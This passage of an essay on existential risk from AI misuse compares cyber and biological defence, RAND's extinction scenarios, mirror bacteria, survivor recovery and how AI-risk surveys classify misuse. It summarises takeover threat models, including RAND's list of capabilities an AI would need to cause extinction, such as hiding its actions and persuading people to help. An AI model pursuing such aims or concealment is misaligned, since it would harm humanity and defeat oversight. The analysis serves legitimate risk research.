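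Glasswing gave defenders the better AI first, which is close to what the aligned-defender argument requires. Anthropic says it has helped secure critically important software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Attackers need to exploit flaws, whereas defenders mostly need to find and fix them. If the review is right, the defenders' advantage came largely from restricted access and will shrink when others can get a comparable model.

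Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

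The defenders found these flaws first and probably prevented a great deal of damage. It is less clear how much AI helped defenders relative to attackers, because nobody knows when people would have found the flaws without it, or whether fear of AI-assisted attackers was justified. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, so every website that is slow to install the fix becomes an easier target.

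Defenders can avoid that race by proving in advance that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Earlier proofs of this kind took years of expert work, including 20 person-years for the core of one operating system. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a proof rules out a whole class of flaws at once, so an attacker gains nothing by searching harder for them. But a proof covers only the stated properties, so proving that a program can't crash doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password.

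### Repairing software and protecting people

The defenders in the PHP case were fast in large part because they were fixing software. PHP's maintainers wrote each fix once, and millions of computers could copy it almost for free. If a fix causes trouble, the owner can usually restore the old version. Taking a website offline for a day also does little harm.

A vaccine has to be safe as well as effective, and part of testing it is waiting to see what happens to the people who receive it. Factories then have to make every dose, and health workers have to reach people who may refuse it. AI might shorten the design stage from weeks to hours, but the later stages mattered at least as much in the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can keep a whole population isolated for long while these stages are completed.

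Biological defense has no close equivalent to proof either. Engineers can prove things about a program because they have its complete text and know the rules it follows, but nobody has a comparable description of the human immune system. Air filters and masks come closest, since they work against many diseases at once.

The cybersecurity evidence therefore supports the argument best when an attack is carried out through computers, as part of the officers' coup could be. It gives much less reason to expect that a health ministry with excellent AI would stop the sect.

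Each trial measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. None sets attackers against defenders, whereas the aligned-defender argument is about what happens when both sides have AI. The trials also include no stand-in for holding power over unwilling people for years, or for damage that humanity can't repair. A contest in which both teams had AI would come closer to testing that argument, but it would still use a harmless task and end after a few weeks.

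## Whether a misuser's catastrophe would be irreversible

The sect's pandemic counts as an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and no experiment can show whether it would recover from an attack that killed most people.

### Severity thresholds

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. The table applies four severity thresholds to a world of 8 billion people.

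| Threshold | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people dead, as in some forecasts | 800 million | 7.2 billion |
| Bostrom's devastation: 15% dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade | 1.2 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 90% dead, as in Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" | 7.2 billion | 800 million |
| Extinction | 8 billion | None |

The world had about 800 million people in the mid-1700s and about 6.8 billion in 2009. Losing 15% of humanity would be horrifying, but it would leave more than enough people to run a modern economy.

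Bostrom deliberately chose a low threshold for catastrophe because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify much more surveillance and global governance. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but mostly leaves it aside.

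### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample, considering whether an AI could kill everyone without addressing whether it would try.

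They examined three routes to human extinction, beginning with nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they expected some people to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team found pandemics harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither rule out extinction by this route nor determine whether it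 was likely.

The last route was to overheat the planet deliberately. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

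In any of these scenarios, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. A human misuser could supply the objective, as the sect does. The team treated the objective as essential because they did not find extinction plausible unless somebody was trying to cause it.

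### An attacker who dies before the end

To meet the requirement of operating without humans, an actor has to survive. Vermeer explains that full extinction would take further action even after society began to collapse. In the pandemic scenario, someone or something would have to find the isolated communities and kill them. The sect's members couldn't do this because they die in the early weeks. If RAND's reasoning is right, the sect would kill an enormous number of people but not end humanity.

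The sect might try to leave an AI behind to kill the survivors. But the RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI currently depends on to shut down once enough people had died. The sect would therefore need machines that could power and repair themselves for years, which is far more than help with making a disease. This obstacle will weaken if such machines become common.

The overheating scenario requires the attacker to persist at a different stage, before the gases are released. Once the gases are in the air, they do their damage whether or not the attacker is alive. To get that far, the attacker has to run a huge chemical industry and conceal its purpose, which thirty people could not do. A state could come closer, but its leaders would usually want to survive.

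The officers who seized power would find it easier to meet RAND's conditions, since they would remain in control and have people to maintain their machines. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, makes a similar point about AI in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom need to kill most of their opponents. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. A conqueror who later wanted everyone dead could kill them at any pace and by any means.

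This is a good objection to treating RAND's analysis as a conclusion about all AI risk, but it doesn't apply to the sect, which never gains control of anyone. It also shows why a death toll is a poor test for domination, since a permanent tyranny could begin with very few deaths.

The RAND team looked only for human extinction and did not count societal collapse. Their analysis therefore supports the claim that the sect would probably leave survivors, but it provides much less evidence on whether those survivors could rebuild, so what Ord calls unrecoverable collapse remains possible.

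### Mirror bacteria

An attacker would not need to stay active if the harm could spread and last on its own. This is why Greenblatt's example of mirror bacteria matters so much to the question of recovery. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces the worry about mirror life to 1992, when chemists at Purdue University remarked that ordinary life could not attack mirror organisms that escaped from a laboratory.

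In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a much fuller warning in the journal *Science*, with a long technical report. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) notes that several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria. The group now urged that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

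WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) summarises their reasoning. Immune systems and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so mirror bacteria might escape both. They could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species, perhaps causing irreversible ecological disruption and threatening the food supply. Scientists could probably develop some treatments for people, but making and distributing them quickly would be extremely difficult. Protecting every affected species and the wider environment would probably be impossible.

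Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why people could not simply remove the bacteria afterwards. Chemicals might protect a small area, but people would have to keep applying them because the bacteria would keep returning. An introduced predator would not solve the problem either, because in a well-mixed population it starves as its prey becomes scarce, so some of the prey survives. The bacteria might often fail to establish themselves in new places, but wherever they succeeded they would be almost impossible to remove, so the risk would grow with every arrival. Cooper and Sweere compare the result to "ink dropped in water".

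Other institutions have reached similar conclusions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that even a small initial population could spread widely and do irreversible damage. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no containment method that would offset the risks. These assessments are not fully independent of the original warning, because some of the same scientists and organisations are involved. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject.

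Nobody has made a mirror organism, so all of this is inferred from mirror molecules, known immune disorders and ordinary invasive species. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study that emphasises that a shortage of suitable nutrients and other ecological constraints might limit the bacteria. The study narrows one part of the threat but does not settle whether mirror life would be safe. If the limits are strict, the bacteria might survive in only a few places and do little harm there.

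WHO also reports that making mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances, so the sect could not do it today. AI might shorten that time, as Greenblatt suggested, but it would have to give much more help than novices received in the Cambridge laboratory.

Even if nobody could remove the bacteria, humanity might still recover. People already live with many diseases they can't eradicate, and some people might find ways to protect their homes and crops from this one. But unlike an ordinary pandemic, the bacteria would still be there when survivors came out of hiding, and might kill the plants and animals they needed for food.

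### What survivors would have

Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the survivors of a collapse would die out, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* She drew on history, books and interviews with experts, and described the work as a first step. By collapse she means that effective government and nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communications fail together for more than six months. The table gives her best guesses about extinction within roughly a generation.

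| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Passes 50% |

Her first reason for optimism is that survivors of the initial disaster could live for a while on the food left in shops and warehouses. She expects that, after a period of hoarding and violence, these supplies would keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years. This "grace period" would give them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. If a nuclear winter had made normal farming impossible, they might need other ways of getting food for up to a decade.

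The survivors would also keep some of the necessary knowledge. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom could carry on without industrial supplies. She also considers the Franklin expedition as contrary evidence. More than 100 of its members, though fit and well equipped, died after becoming stranded in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived by hunting techniques that the explorers had never learned. After a worldwide collapse, it would matter a great deal whether the survivors included people who knew how to grow food, and whether others could reach them.

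Humanity could continue with very few survivors. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number of people needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000. She adds that a smaller population would be more likely to go extinct, but not certain to. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

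Her strongest argument is that survivors in different places would face different dangers. A drought might kill one group without affecting another on a different continent. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

She acknowledges that the conclusion depends heavily on that independence. If there is also a 5% chance that some danger kills every group, the total chance of extinction rises from about 0.03% to just over 5%. Mirror bacteria that spread through soil, water and animals might be such a danger, and so might the greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario. An ordinary pandemic is less likely to kill every group, because a group that stayed isolated long enough might outlast it.

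Rodriguez worries that isolation could also harm survivors, because small groups that avoid each other for fear of infection might remain too small to last. She leaves for later work the questions of whether civilisation might stagnate indefinitely after a collapse and whether it might recover into a permanent tyranny. Ord's foragers, who survive but never rebuild, would count as a success in her table, although Ord would class that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

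### One attack, or several

A single disease is unlikely to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly every community and kill or sterilise nearly everyone in it. For engineered diseases, the review cites both a 2017 judgement that the chance of extinction is extremely low and Ord's much higher estimate of existential risk. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that natural barriers and human responses make it hard for any disease to wipe out humanity, though they expect biotechnology to make those barriers easier to overcome.

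The usual reply is that attackers need not rely on one disease. The review itself finds extinction most plausible when one or more pathogens combine with other causes. According to The Sociable, the RAND team similarly said that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if an attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors had gathered. Somebody would again have to act after the disease had spread, or prepare the later attack in advance.

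Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how a small group might get a state to cause the destruction. Terrorists could stage an attack and plant evidence that a rival nuclear power was responsible, in the hope of starting a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this unreliable, because it depends on how leaders react and would probably work only when tensions were already high. A world in the middle of an engineered pandemic might well be that tense, even if nobody planted any evidence. A war could then follow the pandemic even if the sect had not survived.

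Repeated attacks could in principle reduce the population to Rodriguez's danger zone. If each killed 99% of the people then alive, the first would leave 80 million, the second 800,000 and the third 8,000. But each attack would also kill most of the people who might carry out the next. At Bostrom's rough figure of one person in a million, the apocalyptic residual would shrink to about 80 people after the first attack and probably to one or none after the second. Any who remained would also have lost the laboratories, suppliers and AI services that made an attack possible. Several attacks launched close together are therefore more dangerous than the same number spread over generations.

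The RAND team warned that a smaller population living without modern institutions would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first disaster to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez set this possibility aside. Her argument about scattered groups still partly applies, because most earthquakes, droughts and epidemics would not affect all of the groups, though a very large volcanic eruption might.

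Rebuilding could bring the original danger back. In Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear bombs, the destruction ends only when society has become too poor to make more of them. The survivors remember how the bombs work, so somebody can build another as soon as people can again make glass and generate electricity. If the survivors forget, later physicists will rediscover the method. A dangerous biological technique might also return once people had rebuilt their laboratories. Recovery would then be temporary unless the new civilisation learned to prevent such attacks. It would at least know that they were possible, which might make it more willing to accept strict controls.

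An attack far too small to cause collapse could also raise later risks. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of terrorists who use synthetic biology to kill many people, after which governments ban or heavily restrict research in the field. If a much worse natural pandemic or a military bioweapon then appeared, scientists might lack the tools to stop it. But the attack might instead lower those risks by persuading governments to buy masks, improve ventilation and watch for outbreaks.

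### Combining the two probabilities

The chance of an existential catastrophe through destruction depends on how likely the disaster is and on how likely humanity is never to recover from it:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery | catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given that". "No recovery" covers both extinction and permanent collapse. The formula doesn't apply to a bloodless seizure of power, which could be permanent without causing a catastrophe of this kind.

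The probability of a catastrophe and the probability that humanity fails to recover from it must use the same death-toll threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that misusers have a 4% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity this century, and that humanity would fail to recover from 1% of such catastrophes. The existential risk is then 4% × 1% = 0.04%. Now suppose that only catastrophes killing at least 90% of humanity are unrecoverable, that the chance of one this century is 0.2%, and that humanity would fail to recover from 20% of them. The risk is again 0.2% × 20% = 0.04%. But combining the 4% from the first threshold with the 20% from the second would give 0.8%, which is twenty times too high.

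## Which estimates of AI risk include destruction by misusers

If the sect succeeded with AI's help and humanity never recovered, some people who had published a probability of existential catastrophe from AI would count the event under AI, and others would count it under disease. One well-known estimate wouldn't cover it at all. Two forecasters with different numbers may therefore agree about what is likely to happen and differ only in their event definitions, the wording that determines what counts as the event and which cause it belongs to.

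Most of the best-known estimates date from 2020 to 2023, before AI could do much of what it does now, so they are out of date as forecasts. Their definitions still matter, partly because newer surveys have reused them.

### Leaving misusers out

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of one particular kind of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He broke the catastrophe down into six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

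1. People become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over humans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and do enormous damage (he suggests more than $1 trillion).
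5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

The sect's attack doesn't fit the fourth claim. The company that designed the AI would not have wanted it to help kill everyone, but an AI that helps a murderous customer isn't seeking power for itself. Carlsmith excludes such cases because his subject is "a very specific type of worry", not because he judges misuse unlikely. He says there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophes. He also points out that designers may have bad intentions, and treats that as part of a broader problem mostly outside his report.

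Carlsmith lists biological weapons among the means that a power-seeking AI might use against people. Under his definition, deaths from a pathogen would count if an AI released it to weaken its human opponents, but not if the AI designed it because the sect asked for it.

Carlsmith calls his figures lower bounds because AI could seize power before 2070 even if one of his six claims turned out to be false. He is not referring to misuse, which would also add to the figures, though the report doesn't estimate how much.

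### Asking about AI in general

The surveys run by the research group AI Impacts use a much wider definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a version of the question with a different cause or an added time limit.

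| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The sect's pandemic would count under the first two wordings if advances in AI had made it possible and it led to extinction. It would not naturally count under the third, because the sect controls its AI. Subtracting the third figure from the first might therefore seem to give the risk from everything except loss of control, including misuse.

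The result is minus 5 percentage points for the medians and minus 3.2 for the means. These can't be probabilities, because a broad category of events can't be less likely than one part of it. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is too large to attribute comfortably to chance, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction (15.7% against 20.5%).

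Perhaps the words "inability to control" brought a vivid danger to mind and "future AI advances" did not. If so, many people who answered the broad question may not have thought about misusers such as the sect, and their estimates may leave out that risk even though the question's wording included it.

The researchers did worry about misuse when asked about it. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same share chose those answers for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These scenarios are milder versions of the sect's pandemic and the officers' rule. The answers can't be converted into probabilities, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely, disastrous, or both.

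Newer surveys still use the broad wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The organisers adapted the question by adding a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI and offering ranges instead of a blank space. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Because of these changes, and because people who go to a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most, the result is weak evidence of how AI researchers' opinions have changed since 2023. It also doesn't show which catastrophe the audience had in mind.

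Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the original question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%. Kauk then told each model to suppose the catastrophe had happened and choose its most likely primary cause from a list of four. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in 0% after rounding.

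That 0% is the share of answers that named malicious use, not the probability the models gave it. If every model had put loss of control at 60% and malicious use at 25%, the result for malicious use would still have been 0%, because each model could name only one cause. The answers are also weak as independent evidence. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and suggests that the answers largely repeat what people have written. To that extent, the 2026 figures repeat the older human estimates, including their definitions.

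### Counting it as a disease

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risks from AI and disease separately. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

Ord explained his estimates in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For AI, he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future as a result, which gives a 10% risk overall. For engineered pandemics, he considered laboratory research that makes diseases more dangerous, biological warfare, and groups that want to kill everyone. He thought the research contributed little of the risk. He gave most weight to the possibility that someone would deliberately try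 to cause widespread death, a factor absent from natural pandemics.

The sect belongs in the pandemic row, however much AI helps it. Ord confirmed this in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, where he discussed, under pandemics rather than AI, chatbots that help people make pathogens. He didn't regard such help as a new kind of risk, since biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. But he expected language models to speed up that spread and increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities.

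Classifying risks by weapon is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy air filters, but it misleads someone who wants to know how much risk AI creates. For example, if AI's help accounted for half of the risk in Ord's pandemic row, the existential risk involving AI would be about 11.7% (10% plus 1.7%), but the AI row would still show 10%.

Ord's estimates are also too coarse to show much of a change. He gave no new figures in the 2024 talk because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he said none had moved that far. He warned in the book that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for engineered pandemics means between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. AI could double the risk of an engineered pandemic and leave it within that range, so the unchanged estimate of 1 in 30 is poor evidence that AI has made little difference.

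It is harder to tell which of Ord's estimates covers the officers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, lists five problems that "unaligned AI" might cover. One is an AI that faithfully obeys a malicious or power-hungry person. Ord mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as a further threat, but according to the commentary, it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes it. His calculation in the interview suggests that it doesn't, because that calculation is about humanity losing control to something more intelligent. The officers' rule might instead belong with dystopian scenarios, which Ord groups with other risks from human activity, at a combined chance of 1 in 50.

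The pandemic row is itself disputed, so moving part of it into an AI total brings that dispute along. Thorstad reports that leading effective altruists put the existential risk from biology by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%, with Ord's estimate the highest. He thinks the whole range is too high, and notes that many of the separate estimates published by Millett and Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude lower.

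### Combining it with tyranny and war

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about misuse directly. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to give the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that occurred.

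Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system that quickly dominates the world, many systems that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, and systems that steer the world towards easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The fourth was a war between humans that would not have become a catastrophe without AI. The fifth was misuse, defined as "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors causes an existential catastrophe". This excluded misuse in a war that AI developments had brought about. Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

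The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These researchers therefore considered misuse about as likely as any one of the three misaligned AI scenarios, which had a combined probability of 50% for the median respondent.

The respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random. The list of scenarios may also have affected the results. It divided misaligned AI into three scenarios and presented misuse as one, and people might have spread their probability differently if the division had been the other way round.

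The definition of misuse covers both the sect and the officers, provided that the officers' rule is permanent and terrible enough. One respondent might have given 12% while thinking of a dictator and another while thinking of a plague, and nobody can tell their answers apart afterwards. If a state released the same plague during a war caused by AI, the outcome would count as war instead. Categories like Martin's, which treat totalitarianism as a separate outcome, would have avoided some of this ambiguity.

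Kauk's survey has the same problem. His description of malicious use gives AI-enabled bioterrorism as an example, but also propaganda, censorship and surveillance.

The answers to Clarke and colleagues are conditional probabilities, so they give the risk from misuse only when multiplied by the overall risk from AI. Carlsmith's 10% can't serve as the overall risk because it leaves out misuse. If misaligned AI makes up half of the total, as the median respondent thought, a 10% risk from misaligned AI implies a total of 20%, and the 12% share for misuse comes to 2.4%. Treating Carlsmith's 10% as the total would halve the result to 1.2%. These figures are only illustrative, since they combine different people's opinions.

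The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came closest to separating destruction from domination. In 2023 he broke down his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
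| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The sect belongs in the second row and the officers in the third. The rows don't completely separate the risks, because terrorism is grouped with war, and dystopia is grouped with unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy. Christiano also said that he wouldn't describe all of this as risk from AI. If AI speeds up all of science and people then die from another new technology, he considers that a different cause, although he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

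The 9% may overstate the existential risk. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, but he added the whole 9% to a total for irreversible outcomes. When a reader asked about such terms, he replied that he had treated this chance as close to the chance of extinction and had been imprecise. Luisa Rodriguez thought extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died. If humanity failed to recover from only a tenth of these disasters, the 9% would fall to 0.9%, and the total from 46% to about 38%.

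Lists of estimates leave out such details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% in a list it introduces as estimates of extinction risk, although he put the chance of most humans dying at 20% (11% from takeover plus the 9% above). It does warn that people define "doom" differently and often give no time frame.

The list also includes Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, he was combining failures of the AI itself with harm done by people, organisations and states. Amadori and colleagues introduce the list as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but the definition of "p(doom)" they cite covers any existentially catastrophic outcome of AI. A reader could easily mistake a figure that includes harm by terrorists and dictators for a figure for rogue AI, and then count misuse twice.

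### Counting it twice, or not at all

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) for separate probabilities of human extinction by 2100 from AI and from engineered pathogens. AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI, and biology experts gave a median of 1% for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters gave medians of 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

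A pathogen that somebody engineered with AI's help could plausibly fit both questions. Adding the answers would then count it twice. The correct rule is:

P(AI or pathogen) = P(AI) + P(pathogen) − P(both)

If the experts had put a 0.5% chance on extinction from a pathogen made with AI and included it in both answers, the combined risk would be 3.5% rather than 4%. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two figures, so for the superforecasters it is at most 0.01%, and double counting could hardly affect their total.

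The opposite mistake, leaving a risk out of both figures, could be more serious. An AI expert might leave the sect's pandemic for biologists to count because the weapon is a disease, while a biologist might leave it out because they don't follow AI closely. The total would then be too low, and nobody could work out from the answers by how much.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This definition is so broad that it could cover much of biological risk. A reader pointed out that if nobody had built advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroyed civilisation, the war would count as a catastrophe due to AI as long as a well-aligned AI would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include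 such cases but should have made this clear.

By the same reasoning, the sect's pandemic would count even if its members had never used AI, so long as better use of AI would have stopped them. It would presumably go under "other scenarios", since nobody misused AI. Every plague that aligned defenders could have prevented but didn't would count as an AI catastrophe. Adding Ord's pandemic estimate to a total that uses this definition would therefore count many of the same disasters twice. Probably few respondents read the definition so literally.

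The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides all AI catastrophes into those that involve losing control of an AI system and those that don't, to avoid gaps and overlaps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay puts the existential risk at 5.7% with loss of control and 6.0% without it, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The second figure covers every case in which people keep control of the AI, so it includes nuclear wars that AI makes worse as well as pandemics that people engineer with AI's help.

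The calculation starts with two forecasts from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. They gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. The essay multiplies these to get 17%, divides by a 65% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 to get 26%, and assigns about two-thirds of that to catastrophes without loss of control.

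However, Metaculus users could also name biology or nuclear war as the cause. If they put AI-assisted pandemics under biology, the 46% excludes those pandemics, and the essay assigns to misusers and warring states some of the probability that the forecasters meant for failures of AI. The 6.0% would then be too high in one respect and too low in another. The essay admits that it is unclear how Metaculus users arrived at their answers.

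The essay also assumes that humanity would fail to recover from about 35% of catastrophes without loss of control (23 out of every 65) and about 63% of catastrophes with loss of control. The 35% is far higher than Rodriguez's work would suggest for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but the essay's definition also includes permanent dystopias, which may kill few people.

### The sect's pandemic in each estimate

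The table assumes that the sect could not have succeeded without AI and that its pandemic killed everyone. Survey figures are medians.

| Estimate | Event | Respondents | Figure | Where the pandemic would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | 1 in 10 | Probably not here |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | 1 in 30 | Here, under biology |
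| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power | Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Nowhere |
| Clarke and colleagues, misuse | Share of existential catastrophes due to AI | 75 researchers | 10% to 12.5% | Here, with tyranny |
| Christiano, deaths without takeover | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Christiano | 9% | Here, with war |
| Grace and colleagues, AI advances | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | Under AI, with every other cause |
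| Grace and colleagues, inability to control AI | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 AI researchers | 10% | Nowhere |
| Grace and colleagues, dangerous groups | Groups use AI to make tools such as engineered viruses | AI researchers | 73% substantially or extremely concerned | Here, but with no probability |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts; superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% | Possibly here |
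| Persuasion Tournament, engineered pathogens | Extinction by 2100 | Biology experts; superforecasters | 1%; 0.01% | Here, and possibly under AI too |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Existential catastrophe without loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | The essay's authors | 6.0% | Here, with war and other causes |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Audience at Harvard | 40% to 60% | Under AI, with every other cause |
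| Kauk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 241 language models | 10% | Under AI; almost none chose malicious use as the main cause |

No row gives a separate probability for existential destruction by people misusing AI. Christiano's 9% and the essay's 6.0% come closest, but both include wars between states. The figures also can't be ranked by pessimism, because some cover the ten years after an invention, some cover a century, and one is a share of a total that the survey didn't measure.

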